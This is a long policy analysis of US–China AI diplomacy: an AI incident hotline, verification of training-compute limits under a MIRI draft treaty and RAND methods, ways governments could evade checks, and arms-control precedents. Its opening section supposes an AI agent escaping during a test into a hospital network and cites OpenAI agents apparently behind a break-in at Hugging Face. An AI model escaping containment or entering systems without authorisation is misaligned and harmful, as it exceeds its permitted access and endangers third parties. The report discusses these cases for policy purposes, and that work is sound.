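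### How an incident channel would work

By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or that the new dialogue had held a session of its own. To see how the channel could work, suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. The company notices and tells the US government. An official decides whether the incident is serious enough to report, and a duty officer contacts a counterpart in Beijing with enough information for the hospital to block the agent. Chinese officials confirm receipt, and a fuller explanation follows when the company knows what went wrong.

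The two governments have not said publicly how they would handle any of these steps. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed on what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent accessing a website or other internet resource in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In that example, Triolo's trigger would lead to a call as soon as the agent gained access, rather than after the hospital shut down. An early trigger gives the other side time to act, but it also means many more calls, and officials who receive one every day may stop treating them as urgent.

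Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks with AI. A government is unlikely to report its own attack, so the channel is most useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists. Bessent has mentioned both kinds of threat as possible subjects for the talks, citing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

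Triolo suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions could run the channel. Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*, proposed putting Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge of a permanent dialogue, because earlier US–China talks had stalled in bureaucracies that lacked the authority to make decisions. He also wanted China's security ministries and armed forces to take part, since civilian regulators cannot deal with some of the worst risks.

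The hardest question may be what to share. To block an agent, the hospital needs to know which network addresses it uses and how it got in. If the agent got in through a flaw that nobody has fixed, the warning also reveals that flaw to Chinese intelligence. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Even a perfect agreement between the governments would fail if companies reported incidents to them too late. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack says the break-in took place on 11–13 July and that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report to Beijing for a week. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives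 are in immediate danger. China requires most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but it wrote that rule mainly for the victims of attacks, not for developers whose agents attack someone else's network.

If companies report accidents late, a channel between the two governments can be worse than none. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington calls promptly after 80% of accidents and, to deceive Beijing, after 20% of attacks, a call raises the probability of an accident to 80% and silence lowers it to 20%. But if Washington hears of most accidents too late to call, Beijing can infer almost nothing from silence. A Chinese government that still expected prompt calls would then mistake an accident for an attack. The two governments should therefore tell each other how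 quickly their companies have to report.

### Would anyone answer?

China and the United States have had emergency lines for years. They agreed on one between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Even so, American officials have repeatedly failed to reach the Chinese military when they most wanted to:

| Crisis | What the Americans tried | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
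| April 2001: an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Diplomats and commanders phoned Chinese officials | No senior officer took their calls for hours |
| August 2022: China holds large exercises after Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general tried to reach their counterparts | No reply, and Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks |
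| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart | China's defence ministry refused |

Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

Earlier channels failed for political rather than technical reasons. Chinese officers have little authority to speak to foreigners before the party leadership has settled its position, and Beijing breaks off contact to show displeasure. After the balloon incident, Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. An AI channel could fail for the same reasons, and would be most likely to fail during a dispute over Taiwan, when a stray AI agent would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

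One reason to expect better is that a warning about a runaway agent would help the country that received it. In each of those crises, Washington wanted to explain itself or demand an explanation, and Beijing lost little by staying silent. The channel will probably work better when one country reports that its own agent has entered the other's network than when it asks whether the other is responsible for an agent, because answering could mean admitting fault.

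The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow named the cable routes and the equipment, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour. When war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, the Soviet and American leaders used the line to explain what their forces were doing. Similar tests would be an easy way to find out whether an AI channel between Washington and Beijing works, and a few months of prompt replies would be better evidence than any summit statement. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

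### What limits would the Trump administration accept?

Trump's public statements do not show a settled policy. In September he said "whoever wins AI wins". In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen. In the same speech, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, he called the technology almost completely good but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his speech with Xi's. Yet on the day of the speech he also told NBC he favoured minimum guardrails, and the next day he promised joint guardrails.

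These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents, or if by guardrails he means rules against accidents and misuse that would not limit the pace of development. The second reading has more support. At the briefing where he promised guardrails, Trump also said he would keep pushing for new data centres. On the same day, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Domestic pressure may also have contributed to the announcement, which KJZZ linked to a series of technology outages that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

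Bessent has come closest to a concrete plan. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments used similar tests for hacking skill, each could more easily interpret the other's warnings. But exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to run the tests, publish the results or hold back a model that fails. Tests before release would also miss models that companies use only internally, and sharing the methods could help a rival improve its products.

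Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump's position at home has also weakened since Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the result left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. He can run a hotline or exchange testing methods without Congress, but a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

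### Misunderstanding, use and development

The commitments made so far would affect how well the governments understand each other, how they use AI, and what their companies build.

| Commitment | Form | What it asks of each government | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | One meeting | Nothing further | Understanding |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Public statement by both presidents | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | Use |
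| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Broad statement on the relationship | Keep talking | Understanding |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Separate texts that largely match | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Understanding |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Separate texts that largely match | Set up the channel | Understanding, if both sides use it |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Bessent's stated expectation | Share methods | Understanding |
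| Military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken, according to Bessent | Keep a human involved, at least in major operations | Use |
| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Spoken, according to Trump | Nothing yet | Unknown |

No commitment so far restricts development. Nobody has said what the joint guardrails are, so they could become the first to do so. They would have to specify something a company may not train, or a condition it must meet before training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the business left over for that meeting is tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

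## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China could probably check compliance with a high limit on training runs, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, if they admitted each other's inspectors to their largest data centres. A limit a hundred times lower would be much harder to verify, because a country could break it at a site that satellites might never find. Inspectors would have to search more sites more closely, and each government would worry about what else they might learn.

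### Why inspections can reveal too much

Rivals could often agree to buy fewer weapons and be no less safe, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that the usual explanation, fear that the other side would cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argued that governments refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They called this the transparency–security trade-off.

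Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

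A limit that each side can check with its own spies and satellites needs no inspections. For any other limit, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Let λ be the chance each month that a secret project succeeds, and τ the chance each month that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. Let G be the gain from success, k the monthly cost of trying, and S the value of the agreement, which the cheating country loses if it succeeds or gets caught. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating does not pay if

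S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 10%, inspectors need at least a 33% chance each month of detecting the project. If faster AI progress doubles λ to 20%, the minimum rises to 88%. If neither country will tolerate inspections intrusive enough to raise the chance above 60%, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second, even though neither government has become more hostile.

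Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. AI models fit most of that description. Their weights can be stored on a portable drive, and an engineer can memorise a useful training method. An inspector who read a company's code to confirm the size of a training run would also learn how the company trains its models. A data centre under inspection might also hold customers' records or be used for military work.

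Chips are much easier to inspect. They are expensive, they sit in large buildings that mostly belong to civilian companies, and counting them reveals little about the models they train. Inspections would also carry different risks for the two countries. American companies have more methods worth copying, while Beijing conceals more about its government and economy, so an inspector could learn more from an ordinary visit to China.

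### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a complete treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these limits:

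| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the coalition's technical staff may examine the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters set the limits low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model.

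Under the draft, owners would have 120 days to place any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would give the coalition's technical staff a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving any. Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

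A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The coalition's council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, though no government used the procedure in the convention's first quarter-century. A veto would arouse suspicion, but a country may obstruct inspectors without having the weapons they are looking for, as Iraq did.

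Foreign inspectors might also get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and the coalition would rely more on instruments there. Limiting access makes the draft easier for governments to accept but gives a cheating government an obvious place to hide a training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their plan would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information. They accepted both drawbacks because they thought racing towards superintelligence would be more dangerous.

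### How large a site would a secret run need?

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. It then completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. The table uses an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The last column follows the MIRI draft's judgements about which sites intelligence agencies could find.

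| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9½ months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Almost certainly |

MIRI's own figure for 16 chips is two years rather than five. MIRI assumes that the chips are busy half the time and use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed.

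A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs either a site that is almost impossible to hide or most of a year at a smaller one. If intelligence agencies had a 20% chance each month of finding a smaller site with 10,000 chips, they would have an 88% chance of finding it before the run ended. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only a month at a site with 1,000 chips, so if the agencies had a 10% chance each month of finding that site, they would have a 90% chance of missing the run.

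Both countries have large data centres that openly serve customers, and a satellite image cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer questions or train a new model. Checking compliance with even the higher limit would therefore require inspectors or instruments on site. But there are relatively few sites of this size, and each government probably knows where most of the other's are.

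### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a run that is hard to hide today would soon be easy to hide:

| Years after signing | FLOP needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today | Chips needed to train it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 |
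| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 |

After four years, someone could train the model with 12 chips, fewer than the 16 that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Legal models would improve too, and by then a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

The coalition could cut its limit by two-thirds each year, but it would then have to track down ever smaller groups of chips. If the trend never stopped, even home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. For these reasons, MIRI wants to restrict research.

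The threefold estimate comes from years when research was unrestricted and compute was growing. A ban on large runs would probably slow efficiency gains, because researchers need compute to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much. If efficiency only doubled each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit after nearly seven years instead of just over four.

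In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubted that checks on compute could hold back any given capability indefinitely. They would use the time these checks gained to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, which would require controlling ideas as well as chips.

### Six ways to check

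Baker and colleagues, most of them researchers at the RAND Corporation, studied how a government could check rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. The government would need to find out whether the other side's declared work is what its owners say it is, whether that work follows the rules, whether declared data centres are doing anything else, and whether any data centres are undeclared. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these its rival is worst at checking.

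They described six methods, all of which could help with each task:

| Method | How it would work | Condition in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it runs | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | Unproven, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
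| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report breaches in confidence | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, though some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hackers and intercepted messages | In use |

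Records of who owns each chip would support all six. Inspectors could track chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them, checking a random sample along the way. If 2% of the registered chips had gone missing, inspectors who checked 150 at random would discover at least one missing 95% of the time, whether the register listed ten thousand chips or ten million.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the owner to save copies of the model at intervals. They would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trusted, and see whether the result was close to the next saved copy. Power readings would help show whether the chips had done any other work. These readings have a margin of error, which matters more when the limit is low. In a month, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations, so an error of 5% could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations,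 which is five times MIRI's limit.

The two governments could reduce the trade-off between transparency and security by jointly guarding a small computing centre. If Chinese inspectors wanted to test an American model, they would supply the computers and make sure that nobody tampered with them, while American guards controlled everything that left the building. The only output would be a pass or fail. A single result could not leak the model's weights, which run to trillions of bits, but it could reveal whether the company used a particular method. The company would therefore want to see the test questions in advance, which would let it prepare the model to pass.

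Features built into chips could give the most detailed evidence. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of the necessary technology, and Britain's AISI has used some of it in a trial with Anthropic. But each government would have to trust chips designed by the other country's company. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its and AMD's chip security technology in 2024. Engineers often cannot fix such flaws after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

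Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes quickly, but the technical methods will take longer. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that researchers need two to five years to build chip monitoring that could withstand a competent state cheating in secret. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Adding the monitoring to existing chips could take another one or two years, while replacing the chips could take about four. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the full system would be ready between 2029 and 2035. America's advantage in chips is likely to be most useful before the system is ready, so an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors, employees, spies and switched-off chips.

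Nobody knows how reliably employees would report a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 0.5% chance of reporting a breach, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 76%. With a carefully chosen team of 20, it falls to 10%, and teams may shrink as AI systems do more of the work. Whistleblowers would also probably expose an American breach sooner than a Chinese one. An American engineer can go to Congress or a newspaper, whereas a Chinese engineer who told Washington about a secret training run could face prosecution for espionage. MIRI's proposal would require governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but a government that was secretly breaking the main limit would have little reason to keep that promise.

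### What could evaluators inside a company show?

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a power meter, evaluators with an employee's access could test an unreleased model, read the plans for the next training run, and find out whether a company had waited as long as it promised before using a new model to build its successor. They would be especially useful for pacing, which requires someone to judge whether safety work is keeping up.

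Outside evaluators could show a foreign government much less. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is American and would have to protect the secrets of any company that let it in. METR could tell Beijing that Anthropic had not started a training run above a certain size, but Beijing would have to take METR's word. Washington would be no more likely to trust an evaluator that Beijing had chosen for DeepSeek. Even with evaluators inside every known company, neither side could rule out a secret government project elsewhere. Evaluators' reports would be more convincing if the other government could compare them with physical evidence, such as power records from the same weeks.

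The MIRI draft would allow American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Constant supervision has precedents, such as the two government inspectors resident at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, but those inspectors work for the country whose secrets they see. A Chinese auditor with an employee's access to Anthropic could learn the methods that help keep American models ahead.

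A safer arrangement would let domestic evaluators examine everything and limit foreign auditors to a few agreed yes-or-no questions. The auditors could ask, for example, whether any training run had exceeded the limit, but not how capable the resulting model was. This would also keep each country from learning exactly how close its rival was, knowledge that can make a race more dangerous.

### How a government might get round the checks

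A chip register is only useful if the first inventory is accurate. If 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were left out of the count, the missing 200,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. China's stock is especially uncertain because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. An accurate count would also require many Chinese owners to admit to having chips that American law was meant to keep from them.

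Tracking only new chips would avoid this problem, but Scher and colleagues rejected this because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They propose that police and intelligence agencies look for existing chips through sales records, power use and compulsory reporting. Hidden chips would gradually fail, since AI chips typically last only a few years, but better algorithms would let the remaining ones do more.

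A cheating government could also spread its training over many small sites. If they worked together perfectly, 63 sites with 16 chips each would equal the 1,000-chip site that can complete a 10²⁴ run in a month. In practice, slow connections between sites waste time, but developers are getting better at working around this, which is why MIRI would restrict research on such methods. Baker and colleagues thought that inspectors would struggle to find these sites but that chip records and whistleblowers could still expose them. Cheating this way would be much harder at the higher limit, because a 10²⁶ run would need 6,250 of these sites for a month, and somebody would have to install and maintain the chips at every one.

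Disguising a training run may be easier than hiding a data centre, because a data centre that serves chatbot users could also train a model. Training large models usually requires much faster connections between chips than answering users does, so inspectors could insist on cables too slow for that training. But in the later stages of training, when a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, much of the computing goes into producing those attempts, which looks like ordinary use from outside. Inspectors might therefore catch a company building a new model from scratch but miss one that was substantially improving an existing model.

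Ordinary use of existing models can also advance AI research directly. In August 2025, MIRI's drafters thought this was a small problem, because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence. Little more than a year later, Anthropic's researchers credited AI with much of the company's faster progress. An agreement that let companies keep running their existing models would leave open one of the main routes to better ones. To close it, inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which would reveal the companies' research to them.

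Research that needs little compute is the hardest activity to check. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 AI researchers, and a few hundred may be critical, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach without attracting attention. MIRI's main indirect check would allow only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

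A government could avoid that check by not using its discovery in any approved run until it was ready for a breakout, which means abandoning the agreement and getting ahead before others could respond. If the new method were ten times as efficient, 1,000 chips could do in a month what would otherwise take 10,000. Each government would use the other's chip count to estimate how long a breakout would take, so a secret method would make that estimate far too long.

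## What terms could both governments accept?

The United States wants limits that preserve its lead in AI, and China has little reason to accept such limits. Both governments could accept narrow rules on accidents and misuse today, because those rules would not affect the lead. A limit on training has a better chance if it binds both countries equally, expires after a few years and comes with something China lacks, such as access to chips. Neither government appears to have offered that exchange.

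### Three precedents for unequal rivals

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the leading naval powers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan could keep 315,000, or 60% as much. Japan had asked for 70%. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams and knew that Japan's negotiators had permission to accept 60%, so the American delegation insisted on that figure.

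Japan had good reasons to sign the Washington Naval Treaty. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and the United States could have outbuilt it. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan's smaller fleet the strongest in its own waters. But many Japanese officers considered their country's lower limit a humiliation. When the other powers refused to grant equal limits, Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. It had lasted almost fifteen years without inspectors or any penalty for leaving.

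The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were near parity. In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union, which had far fewer of both, rejected it. By the time talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had almost caught up in missiles. The interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for five years, with land-based launchers held at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. American negotiators could accept the lower number because the United States had more bombers and about twice as many warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The agreement also allowed both countries to fit several warheads to one missile, so they added thousands of warheads without breaking it. A second agreement, in 1979, set equal ceilings.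 The Senate never approved it, but both countries largely observed it until 1986.

China has so far refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms control talks. When the first Trump administration invited it to do so in 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 320 warheads and the United States nearly 6,000. Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said his country would happily take part once the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. By 2025 the institute estimated that China had 600 warheads or more, and Beijing still called the idea of joining neither reasonable nor realistic. China never joined the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

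In the two cases that produced an agreement, the side that accepted the lower number had an advantage the limit did not cover. Japan would be fighting in its home waters, and the United States had more warheads. The Soviet Union in 1964 and China in 2020 were far behind when they were asked to negotiate, and both refused. In AI, China is only six to eight months behind the United States in models but far behind in chips.

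Some people in Beijing also dislike the Cold War precedent. Mark Beall, an American, met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories there in May 2026. He reminded one of them that Washington and Moscow had taken more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The man replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets, Beall reported in the Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

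### Where the comparison with AI fails

Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to naval tonnage. If American and Chinese laboratories had compute in a ratio of five to three and equally good methods, the formula used earlier for chips would put China ln(5/3)/ln 15 years behind, or just over two months. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, projects that the United States will have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027 unless Washington enforces its rules much more strictly. With a lead that large, Washington is unlikely to offer five to three, and Beijing is unlikely to sign a treaty that fixes the ratio at six to one.

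Being behind in nuclear weapons was also easier to accept. A few hundred warheads that survive an attack can destroy the attacker's cities, so China could manage for decades with an arsenal a small fraction the size of the American one. Nobody knows whether a model six months behind the leader's will similarly be enough. It may be if AI strengthens armies and economies gradually, but a six-month lead could be decisive if AI systems start building their successors without human help.

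Negotiators would also have less time. The SALT negotiators needed two and a half years to reach their interim agreement. In that time AI companies would release several generations of models, and the balance the diplomats started from would be out of date. A limit on AI would also take revenue from private companies that can lobby against it, whereas governments ordered every battleship and missile themselves.

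The form of an AI limit also determines whether the country that is behind ever catches up. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries have been advancing at the same pace, and neither copies the other.

| Terms | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Both countries slow to half their former pace | China takes 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level, and never draws level |
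| Both accept a ceiling at today's American level | China draws level after six months |
| Both accept a ceiling one year above today's American level | The United States stops after 12 months, and China draws level after 18 |
| The United States slows to half its pace and China to three-quarters | China draws level after 24 months |

The terms in the first row would double the number of months by which China trails, even though they sound fair. An American who wants to protect the lead will prefer them, and a Chinese negotiator will prefer any of the others. The third row looks like the most promising compromise. Each country could keep improving its models for a while, the rule would be the same for both, and the United States would still have far more chips to run its models on once it reached the ceiling. Those chips could serve the same purpose as the uncounted warheads did in 1972.

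American politicians might still refuse. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and a government that doesn't know this cannot propose a ratio or a date.

### What the main proposals would exchange

The last column below is an inference from how each plan works.

| Proposal | United States | China | If one side breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate on safety and keep the chip controls (Amodei) | Keeps its lead and gives up some speed | Faces less risk from American accidents but stays short of chips | Washington speeds up again, with few new penalties to add |
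| Threaten to throttle China unless both slow down (Salib and Goldstein) | Gets Chinese restraint and gives up speed of its own | Escapes the throttling and slows down | Washington carries out the threat, and China may retaliate |
| Offer chips in return for limits | Gets a limit and revenue, and loses part of its advantage in compute | Gets compute, and accepts a limit and some dependence | Deliveries stop, but China keeps the chips it has received |
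| Build a joint laboratory | Shares the best model and gives up its lead | Shares the best model and gives up a rival project | The departing partner takes what it has learned |
| Begin with narrow risks (Bishop) | Gets warnings and gives up a little secrecy | The same | The talks stop |

Amodei asks the most of China and offers the least in return. In his November essay he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he had asked Washington in a September essay to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, and had urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". These demands have a practical merit, since the controls gain time even if Beijing refuses to talk.

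They are a weak negotiating position. Beijing would be joining an arrangement designed to keep it behind, and the United States would have imposed most of its penalties before the talks began. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argued on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Amodei welcomed the September agreement on a hotline, and his plan could still produce incident reports and shared safety research, but it is unlikely to lead China to limit training.

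In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat is meant to make refusing a deal worse for China, which would then have to race with fewer of the things it needs instead of carrying on as before.

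A threat of this kind works only if it comes with a promise to hold back when the other side complies. Washington would have to leave some trade unrestricted, or offer to lift restrictions already in force, such as the November rule on rented chips. Stricter enforcement may also be too small a threat. Rhodium Group estimated that robust enforcement would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, which by the formula above would add about three months to China's lag. A government that has already turned down American chips might prefer to be nine months behind and free to catch up. Restricting trade more widely would hurt China more, but it would also invite the kind of retaliation that made Trump retreat in 2025.

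Other proposals would offer China incentives instead of threats. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends that the United States seek a fixed, favourable advantage in compute rather than the largest possible one. Washington would let exporters sell China chips whose quality kept pace with what Chinese factories could make, and it could tie the sales to limits on training. Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Those chips would raise China's compute from 2.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents and shorten its lag by more than two months.

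Beijing may not want this concession. It has avoided the H200, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Washington had offered the chips for little in return. China would probably value high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines more. It has sought looser controls on memory, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog that relays reports by Reuters and Nikkei. But memory and machines would help China make its own chips, and Washington would then have nothing left to withhold.

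Rented compute avoids part of this problem, because the owner can switch it off. Before the November rule, rented chips supplied about two-fifths of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Washington could let Chinese developers rent more compute in American data centres and renew their access each quarter as long as they kept within a limit. Each side would then have to trust the other for only about three months at a time. But China would have to do some of its most sensitive work on machines the United States controls, which many Chinese officials would find hard to accept.

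In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed that both governments back a single laboratory and make it the best in the world, so that neither would need to fear the other's model. A leader can sometimes persuade a follower not to race by sharing enough of its discoveries that racing is no longer worthwhile. The closest working example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. But shared technology can be misused. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Partners in a joint AI laboratory could likewise use its methods in secret projects at home.

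The least demanding proposal, Bill Bishop's Strategic AI Dialogue, has the best chance of early agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead delegations that met four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and both men would attend at least two of the meetings. Scientists and officials would work between meetings, some of them in classified channels. Companies would advise but not negotiate. The agenda would start with nuclear command, then cover subjects such as engineered biological threats, AI incidents, financial stability and job losses. Bishop, who drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model, doubted that politics would allow it.

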